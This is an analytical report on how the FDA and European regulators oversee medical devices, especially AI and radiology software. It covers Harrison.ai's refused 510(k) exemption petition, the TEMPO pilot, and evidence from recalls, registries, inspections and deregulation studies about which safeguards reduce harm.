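The FDA's reporting system is not designed to find failures that show up only across many patients, because each report describes a single event. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient is healthy, the software has not necessarily malfunctioned, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients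 and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, and no report about a single patient would reveal that. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, which gives nobody a reason to file a report.

Most of the reports that are submitted concern a few products. For 2010 to 2023, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to AI-enabled devices. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 of them and a blood glucose meter for 275, together 63%. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product types in its table account for 82%.) Users can quickly check a glucose reading or the name of a microbe with a second test, so they have a good chance of noticing a mistake. The makers of these two products may also report problems more diligently than other manufacturers.

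Missed diagnoses sometimes come to light because the patient falls ill and is tested again. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, a heart test, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan then showed that the first result was wrong. The company investigated and blamed a mistake by an analyst, not the software. With a slow-growing cancer, it may be years before symptoms prompt another scan.

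Reports can be missing even when a maker has found a fault and recalled the device. Of the 43 recalled devices in the data from Ren and colleagues, 22 had no adverse event report in MAUDE and no field safety notice in any of 18 European countries. The search relied on the names of devices and makers, so it may have missed some reports. If it didn't, the makers of about half the recalled devices acted on something outside these databases, such as their own tests or minor complaints. These 22 recalls suggest that outsiders who watch only the public reports would miss many faults, including some serious enough for a recall.

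Silent failures make the low recall rate for software alone, 2.1%, hard to interpret. They could also distort the comparison between tested and untested devices. A maker that has never measured its product's accuracy in patients is less likely to notice a decline, because it doesn't know what accuracy to expect, and it may go on selling a poor product without any recall. The threefold gap would then understate the danger of missing evidence, whereas the effect of hardware makes the gap look too large. Recall data are not enough to determine which distortion is greater.

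The *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which the FDA received in December, responded to the agency's request for comments on how to measure the performance of these devices in real use. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association encouraged the FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms. New categories would help when somebody already suspects a problem, but to find the missed cancers in the example above, the hospital or the maker would still have to check the program's answers against what later happened to the patients.

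## Can a company with one clearance be trusted to check its next product?

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company whose software reads X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to leave more of this checking to makers. Under its proposal, a company with one cleared radiology AI tool could sell further tools without review, as long as it monitored their performance, trained their users and met some new transparency rules. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. The proposal came close to self-certification, and the agency could judge it against years of submissions from experienced makers.

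### What the petition asked for

The FDA's request for comment, published in December 2025, covered four types of software (FDA, 2025). Detection software marks suspicious areas on a scan, diagnostic software scores how likely a finding is to be cancer, and a combined type does both. Triage software moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. One clearance for a detection, diagnostic or combined product would exempt a maker's future products of all three types, while a triage clearance would exempt only its future triage products. According to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected products account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list.

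Makers of exempt tools would still have to run a quality system, report adverse events and accept FDA inspections. Comments from the American College of Radiology (2026) also list new duties. Makers would need a plan for monitoring each tool after sale, a way for users to export its results, and instructions inside the software. They could sell only to sites that train their staff and whose users can read the scans without the tool. The petition would keep most of the existing system but remove the step at which somebody outside the company reads the test results and can refuse clearance.

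By law, a petition like this one counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. Harrison.ai filed on 21 or 22 October, so the new route would have opened if the FDA had not responded by about 20 April.

### The case for an exemption

Harrison.ai's main complaint was that American hospitals get narrower tools than hospitals elsewhere. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's response to the refusal, describes software that checks for more than 100 findings at once. In the United States it has clearance for 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the company argued in its petition that makers often cut their products down for the American market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks. Harrison.ai also cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033.

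Reader studies, which test doctors with and without the software, are a large part of the cost. Suppose the FDA wants 50 positive cases of each finding, and 15 radiologists read every case both ways. That comes to 1,500 readings for one finding and 150,000 for 100 findings, not counting scans of healthy patients. Scans with several findings would lower the total, but a company could still reasonably decide to leave out the rarer findings.

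If a tool works, leaving findings out can lead to deaths, and recall databases don't record cancers that an unavailable tool would have caught. Harrison.ai suggested that the FDA track how often makers narrow their products in response to its feedback, which would at least show the size of the problem. But sales in Europe or Australia don't show that a tool helps patients there. The complaint was also mainly about how much evidence the FDA demands, while the petition would have changed who checks it. The FDA could accept cheaper studies and still review them itself.

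The American College of Radiology suggested that the FDA could drop reader studies and rely on tests of the software's own accuracy if only people qualified to interpret scans may use the tool. But software can change how even qualified readers behave. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) cites a large study of older detection software for mammograms. The software did not improve accuracy overall, and some groups of radiologists missed more cancers when they used it. Hospitals had adopted it widely before anyone had good evidence that it benefited patients. Testing the software alone would not have exposed these problems, and the FDA's review of the early products did not expose them either.

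### Supporters and opponents

Most of the 48 comments opposed the petition. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes one supporter, the AI maker Lunit, which argued that repeating the 510(k) process for "every minor software update or new lesion type" adds little safety. But makers can already release minor updates without a new 510(k). The exemption would have mattered mostly for new lesion types and new products, where more can go wrong.

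Lunit also welcomed the proposal's exclusion of "unproven manufacturers". Newcomers would still have needed review, which would have given established companies an advantage. Another maker, RevealDx, had won a clearance that same month but asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely, partly because monitoring after sale is not well established for these products.

The Radiological Society of North America also opposed the exemption, arguing that relying on a developer's track record risks "conflating engineering capability with clinical validity" (RSNA, 2026). A company that has built a good mammography model knows how to build models, but lung scans involve different patients, different physics and different image faults. RSNA also warned of silent failures, such as an urgent scan left in the ordinary queue.

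The American College of Radiology neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition. It expected most makers to act in good faith but feared that some would seek a "strategic" first clearance for a simple tool so they could sell a much more complex one without review. To prevent this, it wanted exemptions to require an earlier clearance for the same type of device, with similar technology and a related medical use, so that clearance of software for chest X-rays, for example, would not exempt software for chest CT.

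The college also pointed out that exempt products would have no public 510(k) summary, which would have removed much of the evidence needed to judge whether the exemption was working. It proposed public information sheets, random FDA audits, and mandatory participation in an independent registry that compares a tool's performance across hospitals. The college runs such a registry and so has an interest in the idea, but outside data would help with the petition's main weakness, which was that it left companies to monitor themselves.

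### Why the FDA refused

The FDA gave its reasons in a 16-page letter, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency argued that a clearance is a finding about one product compared with one predicate, and does not establish that the maker would use the same methods next time or that those methods would suit a different product. The agency added that a company with a clearance may have no experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device, for example if it bought the device from another firm or hired contractors to build it.

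The agency had some evidence for this from the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had put every submission for these devices on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the methods or results of performance testing. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for similar software, yet their first submissions still lacked adequate evidence.

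Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that if every submission goes on hold, the FDA's expectations may be the problem. The company says testing was the reason "in most cases", whereas Carey says it was the reason in every case. A test that everybody fails is indeed little help in judging who is competent. The figure also covers only one product code, which may be unusually difficult, and only devices that the FDA eventually cleared.

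The holds would be strong evidence against the petition if they had led makers to fix inaccurate software or narrow unsafe claims, but much weaker evidence if the makers had only explained their methods better and then sold the same product. The FDA has the files and could publish how many holds led to each outcome. For now, the holds show that reviewers regularly find gaps that experienced makers missed or thought acceptable, but not how many patients this protected.

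The letter also rejected the idea that experience with one type of software carries over to another. A detection tool finds suspicious areas, whereas a diagnostic tool may score a spot the radiologist has already picked out. Software that finds nearly every lung nodule could still be poor at telling which ones are cancer. Each task needs its own test cases and way of establishing the right answer. Frontier AI developers face a related problem when they use their experience with one model to judge its successor.

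Another dispute concerned whether users would notice mistakes. To exempt a Class II device, the FDA generally considers four factors:

- The device has no significant history of false claims or inherent risks.
- The characteristics it needs to work safely are well established.
- Users can readily detect changes that affect safety before they cause harm, or the changes would not materially increase the risk.
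- Changes are unlikely to move the device into a different class.

The petition stated that radiologists readily detect such changes by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA replied that nobody may know the true answer until the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a correct alert from a false one without a biopsy.

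This also limits what a maker can learn from monitoring. Suppose 20 of the patients scanned have cancer, and the software flags 16 of them. The radiologist confirms those 16 and finds one that the software missed, but overlooks the other three, perhaps reassured by the lack of an alert. If the maker compares its software with the radiologist's reports, the software will appear to have caught 16 of 17 cancers, or 94%, when it actually caught 16 of 20, or 80%. An honest maker with a careful monitoring plan could make this mistake for years unless it also collected later diagnoses.

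The FDA's remaining objection was that each maker would assess its own product's risk and decide whether its monitoring was proportionate to that risk, while the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate the monitoring plans. A maker that underestimated its product's danger would therefore probably monitor it too lightly. An outside check on the plan might keep the first mistake from leading to the second, even if nobody outside the company checked the product.

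### Other ways to trust the firm or the plan

The FDA has tried several ways of reviewing devices less before sale. They differ in what the agency examines instead of a full submission for each product or update.

| Scheme | What the FDA examines before sale | What it leaves to the maker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai's petition | An earlier product | Testing the new product and planning its monitoring | Refused in April 2026 |
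| Software precertification | The company, with a shorter product review | More of the product testing, depending on risk | Ended in 2022 |
| Change control plan | The product, and rules for specified updates | Deciding whether each update passes | In use |
| TEMPO pilot | Safety data and a plan for collecting more | Showing that the product works, while it is already in use | Began admitting makers in July 2026 |

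Precertification came closest to trusting the company. The FDA launched the pilot in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. It planned to assess each company's record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and what it called a proactive culture. Companies that did well could then sell their lower-risk software after a shorter review or without one. This test was more demanding than Harrison.ai's, which required only one earlier clearance.

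The pilot ended in September 2022 without replacing ordinary review. Three senators had questioned in 2018 whether the FDA had the legal power to run it, and the agency found that existing law left it little room. It had to test the idea within the De Novo route, which is only for new kinds of device, so it had few cases to learn from. The FDA concluded that a new approach would need new legislation. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether good companies make safe products, because no group of products reached patients based on a company's assessment alone.

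### Approving updates in advance

The FDA recommended that Harrison.ai use a predetermined change control plan instead. Under such a plan, a maker's submission describes future updates, how the maker will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission each time. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

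For example, a maker of software that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the nodules in a set of 500 test scans, with no more false alarms than before. The maker runs the test and decides whether the version has passed. It therefore certifies its own update, but against a standard that an outsider approved before the maker knew the results.

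Even a fixed standard can fail if a maker gets too many attempts. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains ten such versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The maker could release that version and sincerely report that it met the standard. A good plan would limit attempts or require fresh test data, and it would require the maker to keep a record of every failed version for inspectors.

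Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that these plans do not solve its problem. They work for improvements that a maker can specify in advance, but the company wanted to add many new findings without the studies the FDA expects for each. RSNA saw more promise in the plans and wanted the FDA to require them, but it worried that they rely on makers to monitor themselves. A hospital may run several AI tools from different companies, and no single maker can see how the tools affect one another, so RSNA wanted hospitals and radiologists to also be able to report problems directly to the FDA.

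### Generative AI before authorisation

The FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) went further by letting makers offer certain devices before the agency had authorised them for that use. The pilot is for American makers of digital devices that treat or manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression under a clinician's supervision. The FDA plans to admit about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. It can agree not to enforce the requirement for authorisation, and makers can also ask it not to enforce rules on informed consent and ethics-board review.

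In return, the FDA asks candidate makers for data showing that the device is adequately safe and might benefit patients, a plan to reduce risks and collect data from real use, performance goals and a timetable for seeking authorisation. It suggests interim reports about every six months. The devices are available only through ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that pays for measured improvements in patients' health. A maker still needs authorisation to sell its device more widely, according to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*.

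The FDA had admitted four companies to its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices by 21 August 2026, and two of their products use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Cadence's HypertensionOS helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, and Limbic's Unpacked is a voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. The other two products are a glucose programme from Dexcom and a smartphone app from SonderMind for moderate depression or anxiety. The FDA has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026).

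The FDA refused to exempt cleared companies' radiology tools in April but let a generative AI therapist reach patients in August under TEMPO. TEMPO lets the agency choose each maker, look at its plan and limit who can use the product, none of which the petition provided for. Blood pressure and blood sugar are also easy to measure within weeks, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for years.

The case for admitting Limbic is weaker. The pilot is meant to exclude devices with a potential for serious risk, and some patients with significant depression are at risk of suicide. A human therapist might notice a change in a patient that a voice agent would miss. A clinician's supervision reduces this danger, but how much depends on how often the clinician checks.

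The data from TEMPO may also make the products look better than they are. Patients often join a programme when their blood pressure or depression is unusually bad, and many would improve somewhat without it. Makers cannot tell how much of the improvement their product caused unless they compare its users with similar patients who did not use it. The FDA asks for a statistical plan, so it can insist on a comparison group before the data come in.

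### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026, while it was admitting the first companies to TEMPO. The agency stresses that the paper does not propose any change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counted 26 questions for readers in it. The FDA paper suggests judging risk on two scales, one for what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and one for the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

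It also suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. The maker would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. This may suit software that can answer thousands of questions, since no study could cover them all. But examiners write and mark a doctor's exams. If makers choose their own benchmarks and score themselves, the assessment will be much closer to self-certification than the comparison with doctors suggests.

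Many makers will also build their devices on another company's general-purpose model, and an update to that model could change a medical product without its maker's involvement. According to Covington, the FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished product, and asks what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect such updates. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency information that device makers could cite in their submissions. A maker's good record would be a poor guide to this risk, which comes partly from a supplier whose work the maker does not control.

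*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, called for manufacturer accountability, change control plans and "sandboxes" run by federal and state authorities, in which companies can try products under relaxed rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

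The question closest to Harrison.ai's petition is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device well afterwards. The answer depends on how quickly the maker finds a fault and how many patients the device is used on in the meantime. Suppose a faulty device harms one patient in 1,000 and hospitals use it on 50,000 patients a month. If the maker finds the fault after one month, the device will have harmed about 50 patients, compared with about 600 after a year. Limiting use to 1,000 patients a month would reduce the year's total to about 12, but with only about one case a month, the maker might take longer to notice the fault.

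## Which safeguards reduced harm from medical devices?

Regulators have reviewed products before sale, ordered trials after patients were hurt, relied on private certifiers, inspected factories and supported registries that follow patients for years. To find out whether one of these safeguards reduced harm, researchers need to compare devices that had it with similar devices that didn't. They can rarely do this, because regulators tend to change the rules for a whole type of product at once, and often after much of the harm has happened.

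### Trials ordered after the damage

In May 2011, the year after DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide, the FDA ordered all five companies selling metal-on-metal total hip replacements in the United States to follow patients and examine removed implants. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the agency received results for more than 2,000 failed implants, and on average their parts had worn more than the makers' laboratory tests had predicted before clearance. Failed implants are probably among the most worn, so this doesn't show that the tests were wrong for the average patient. But the tests had not covered some of the conditions in which hips fail, such as a load mainly on the rim of the cup, and the FDA has since helped to develop harsher tests.

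The agency also closed the 510(k) route for these hips. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave makers until 18 May 2016 to apply for PMA. Companies that applied in time could keep selling their hips during the review, and the rest had to stop. Several commenters on the plan had wanted all the hips off the market. No metal-on-metal total hip now has FDA approval, although two resurfacing implants do.

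In August 2001, an expert panel advised keeping these hips in Class III, the highest-risk class, because too little was known to write adequate special controls. The FDA did not require PMA for them until more than 14 years later, and it cleared the ASR XL in the meantime, in 2008. Requiring PMA before then would have forced DePuy to submit evidence about the hip itself, though a short trial might still have missed a fault that took years to appear.

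Nobody has estimated how many injuries the 2016 order prevented. Registries had reported high failure rates for years by then, so surgeons already had good reason to choose other hips. The order can protect future patients, but people who already had the implants still needed monitoring, and some needed another operation.

The FDA followed a similar course with transvaginal mesh, a net that surgeons insert through the vagina to support pelvic organs that have dropped. It warned of serious complications in 2008 and again in 2011. From January 2012 it issued 95 study orders to 34 makers, according to the agency's timeline. It moved this use of mesh to Class III in 2016 and gave makers until July 2018 to apply for PMA. By April 2019 only three products were still on sale, from Boston Scientific and Coloplast. The FDA rejected both companies' applications and ordered them to stop selling the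 products, more than ten years after its first warning.

The companies still had to finish their studies, which found that after 36 months, patients with the Boston Scientific and Coloplast meshes had done about as well, in both effectiveness and safety, as patients whose repairs used only their own tissue. The FDA did not change its position. Its advisers had said that mesh should work better than ordinary repair to justify its use, because mesh can wear through the vaginal wall, a risk that surgery without mesh doesn't carry. That standard is reasonable, but the trials don't show that banning these products spared patients much harm. They also provide little evidence about the meshes that had left the market earlier, which may have been worse.

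Trials ordered late can also resolve doubts about a product in its favor. In 2011 the FDA's advisers found inadequate evidence that mini-slings, small strips of mesh for urinary incontinence, were safe and effective. The agency ordered 14 studies from seven makers. In 2024 it concluded that mini-slings worked as well as traditional slings over 36 months, with similar complications and repeat operations. Patients waited more than 12 years for that answer, which a trial before sale could have provided much sooner.

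### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

If review before sale prevents harm, harm should rise when regulators remove it. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, tested this with two groups of device types. The FDA had moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II, which generally let makers use 510(k) instead of PMA. It had moved another 56, including ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I and dropped the 510(k) requirement for them.

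Rogers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the reclassified types with the change over the same years in similar types that the FDA did not reclassify. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as general growth in reporting, cancels out. The design can show that reclassification caused a change if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reclassifications, and the timing often depended on legislation or bureaucratic delay. For example, the FDA waited ten years to reclassify the contact lenses because key evidence was in makers' confidential files.

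The table gives the results for serious events in MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports. Each effect is the change relative to the comparison types.

| Reports per device type per year | Class III to II: average before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: average before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |
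| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |

Only the two hospitalisation effects are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

For devices that moved to Class I, the estimated falls in reports are larger than the initial numbers of reports. Because a count cannot fall below zero, reports about the comparison types must have risen a great deal, while reports about the deregulated types rose much less or fell. The deregulated products may have become safer, or reporting about them may have become less complete. To check whether lower use explained the difference, Rogers divided the reports by the number of medical procedures for the 15 of the 56 types where this was possible, and found a similar pattern.

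Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. A maker with FDA clearance could argue in court that it had met the government's requirements. Once the FDA stopped requiring clearance, the maker lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. The gains were largest among big companies, which have more to lose in court than small ones that can go bankrupt. Another round of deregulation in 2015, for devices whose makers already lacked the defence, produced no detectable change in safety.

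This explanation depends on how much clearance protected makers from lawsuits. In 1996, in a case about a Medtronic device, the Supreme Court ruled that 510(k) clearance did not block injured patients' claims over design, manufacturing or warnings. The deregulation that Rogers studied came two years later. Rogers maintains that many cleared devices had substantial protection in the 1990s, and lower courts may have taken time to follow the ruling, but the defence was already weaker by 1998. PMA gives makers firmer protection, because the court held in 2008 that it can block such claims under state law. Moving devices to this stricter review may therefore strengthen checks before sale but weaken liability as a safeguard.

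The results for devices that moved from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase, but in the preferred comparison, hospitalisation reports rose by about three a year from a very low base. Two other comparison groups showed increases of almost the same size, though neither was statistically significant. Fiedler, discussing an earlier version of the paper in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, summed up these safety results as "Mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

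Greater use could account for some of the rise. New submissions went from about one a year per device type to about four, so many more patients may have received the devices. Rogers could not adjust for this because too few of the 12 types could be matched to procedures in insurance claims. Even if each device was as safe as before, total injuries could have gone up, along with the number of people who benefited.

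The age of a device type also made a difference. Rogers estimated that easing the rules from Class III to Class II stops adding to the share of serious events once a device type is about 30 years old, and that easing them from Class II to Class I stops doing so at about 63 years. These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. The reasoning behind them is sound, though, because a reviewer has less to discover when engineers already know how a product fails.

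For old, low-risk products, the study is good evidence that dropping 510(k) review did not increase harm. Dropping review also brought more companies into the market and lowered prices for procedures that used the deregulated devices. But the FDA chose these types because they seemed safe, so the result doesn't apply to devices whose risks are new or poorly understood. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check the safety of their devices, but nobody has tested that idea on devices.

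### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

In the European Union, a maker of higher-risk devices hires a notified body, usually a private company, to certify its product before sale. The maker pays the fee and can choose among competing bodies, so the bodies have a reason not to be too demanding.

Such a check can reveal little when a manufacturer cheats. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the company's quality system and paperwork, and announced its visits in advance. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later convicted the company's founder of fraud.

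In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that a product might break the rules. The EU device law that has applied since 2021 requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. An FDA reviewer who relied on PIP's documents might also have missed the fraud, because catching it required checking those documents against what was in the factory.

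*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers a broader group of 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) had been subject to a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjustment for time, medical field, regulatory route and company size, the hazard of an alert or recall was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices as for the US-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

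The EU-first group includes 103 devices that had no US approval. Some makers may have seen problems in Europe and never applied to the FDA, which would concentrate failures in that group. American patients would still have been better off, as they were with DePuy's resurfacing implant, which reached Europe but not the United States. But part of that benefit would have come from the delay, during which Europeans discovered the faults.

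The two systems also required different evidence, so the study cannot separate the effect of a private certifier from that of a weaker standard. It also compares notified bodies with both 510(k) and PMA review. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, 40% of the devices approved in both places took the 510(k) route in the United States, and 58% had an original PMA or a supplement to one. The median gap between EU and US approval was one month for 510(k) devices and about three years for new PMA devices, so any protection from waiting must have applied mostly to the PMA devices.

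*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) reports a similar lag of three to seven years for heart treatments. Of 27 devices newly certified in Europe, only seven also had FDA approval. Wild and colleagues could not find out what clinical data the notified bodies had seen, so they used Austrian assessments from about the same time instead.

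Other researchers met the same secrecy. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* describes an attempt to get approval details and clinical data for 192 devices subject to British safety alerts. Only four manufacturers supplied them. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a notified body that refused a request for data, calling itself "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". An assessor that sees its role this way is a weak substitute for a regulator, and outsiders cannot check its judgement without seeing the evidence.

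### Private reviewers in the United States

The FDA has accredited private reviewers for some low- and moderate-risk devices since the 1990s, and it issued guidance on the programme in late 2024. The maker pays the reviewer, who examines the 510(k) submission and sends the agency a recommendation. Unlike regulators in the European system, the FDA makes the final decision, so a lenient reviewer cannot put a product on the market alone. However, FDA staff may look less closely at a submission that a reviewer has already endorsed.

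It is unclear whether private reviewers catch as many problems as FDA staff. The FDA's public database marks the clearances that private reviewers handled, so researchers could compare recalls between the two groups. They would have to compare similar devices, because the private review programme excludes the riskiest ones and would look safe in a simple comparison even if its reviewers caught no problems.

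### Why a new inspector may see more

Factory inspections have given better warning. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared FDA inspection results with later recalls. It covered 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006, and 2,863 recalls, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). When an investigator visited a plant for the first time, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad result. When the same investigator came back, the result no longer predicted recalls.

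The risk of a recall also rose with each visit the same investigator made to a plant, whatever the result of the inspection. It was 21% higher after the second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that familiarity between investigators and managers may let a plant relax its standards. The third-visit figure is based on limited data, because the study's online appendix lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

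Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and it may inspect plants with problems more often, which would give the same investigator more chances to return. A plant with many repeat visits could then have more recalls because it already had problems. The study controls for some differences between plants and visits but cannot rule this out. It also tests how well inspections predict recalls, without comparing inspected plants with similar uninspected ones.

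Ball and colleagues proposed that no investigator should inspect the same plant twice. They projected about 100 fewer recalls a year, or roughly 20%, for an extra $800,000 in travel costs. A rough check suggests a smaller benefit, because about two-thirds of the inspections were already first visits. If every second visit raised the risk of a recall by 21% and every later one by 57%, replacing them all with first visits would cut recalls by about 8%, or some 34 a year at the study's average rate. Even then, each recall avoided would cost the FDA only about $24,000 in travel. The agency could test the idea cheaply by rotating investigators at a random half of the plants it inspects for a few years.

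### Registries and device codes

Registries can find a bad implant quickly because they record every operation, including the ones that go well. Hospitals report which model the surgeon used and any later repeat operation, so the registry can calculate each model's failure rate and compare it with the others. Adverse event reports alone are not enough to calculate these rates.

The ASR hip is the clearest example, since registries in Australia and in England and Wales exposed its failures. Its five-year failure rate was more than four times the usual rate. Following fewer than 100 patients for five years would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. A registry has thousands of patients, so it can also detect much smaller differences, or detect large ones sooner.

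But a registry can only report a problem. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and kept selling it elsewhere until 2010. Surgeons in other countries could have acted on the Australian figures, and some may have, but the company and regulators were slow. No study has measured how many patients avoided a bad hip because of a registry. Researchers would have to compare how fast surgeons abandoned the same implant in countries with and without a registry.

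The FDA launched an international group of orthopaedic registries in 2011 to combine their data. *From Registry to Reality* describes a growing reliance on registries in the United States, as in Europe, but notes that makers produce data on patient outcomes for only a small minority of devices. Registries suit implants particularly well because repeat operations are easy to count, and they are harder to build for products whose failures don't lead to such an easily counted event.

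Unique device codes could extend some of these benefits to other products, but only once hospitals and insurers record the codes for each patient. Whether the codes have reduced injuries is unknown.

### Rules for choosing a predicate

In 2018 the FDA said it wanted makers to compare new devices with more modern predicates. It considered publishing a list of cleared devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, hoping to pressure makers. The available data suggest that favoring newer predicates might have been a mistake. Everhart's team and Zhalechian and colleagues both found more recalls among devices with newer predicates.

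The agency dropped the focus on age after public comments. As it explains in the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), an old implant may have decades of safety data behind it, whereas newer software may have better protection against hackers. The draft asks makers to list all the suitable predicates and then choose the one that best meets four conditions:

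- Its maker used well-established methods to test it.
- It meets or exceeds the expected level of safety and performance.
- It has no unresolved safety problems related to its use or design.
- It has had no recall related to its design.

The draft also encourages makers to explain their choice in the public summary of their submission. But it is only advice and does not change the legal test for equivalence, so a maker could ignore all four conditions and still get clearance. Schmitt notes that any major change to 510(k) would have to come from Congress.

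Even full compliance with the fourth condition might prevent few recalls, because most of the predicate recalls in the study by Kadakia and colleagues came after the FDA had cleared the newer device. The third condition could do more, because it covers known safety problems that have not led to a recall, but its effect would depend on makers searching honestly for those problems.

The FDA had not finalised its draft predicate guidance when it drew up its plans for fiscal year 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* has two priority lists and places the predicate guidance on a third, "Under Construction", for documents the agency will develop as resources permit. The FDA aims to finalise, withdraw or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years of the end of their comment periods, which for this draft means by about December 2026. RAPS (2025) reported that Abbott, a large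 device maker, asked the FDA to withdraw this draft and two other 510(k) drafts.

### An algorithm that sorts submissions

Zhalechian and colleagues proposed a different use for information about predicates. Their program estimates each new device's risk of recall from what the FDA knows on the day of submission, including the product type, the maker's country, and the age and recalls of its predicates. In the version they studied most closely, the program recommends clearance if the estimated risk is below 6.0% and rejection if it is above 17.7%. An FDA committee reviews the devices in between. The program sets both cut-offs to limit mistakes while keeping the committee's workload below a set level.

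The researchers trained the program on 70% of the cleared devices in their data and tested it on the rest. They reported a 32.9% improvement in the recall rate and a 40.5% reduction in workload. The next table converts their results into numbers for 1,000 typical submissions.

| Program's recommendation | Devices | Later recalled | Never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 284 | 9 | 275 |
| Send to FDA committee | 595 | 60 | 535 |
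| Reject | 121 | 34 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 103 | 897 |

(The paper describes 8.9% of accepted devices as later recalled and 9.7% of rejected ones as free of recalls. Its other figures fit only if these are shares of all recalled and all unrecalled devices, which is how the table treats them.)

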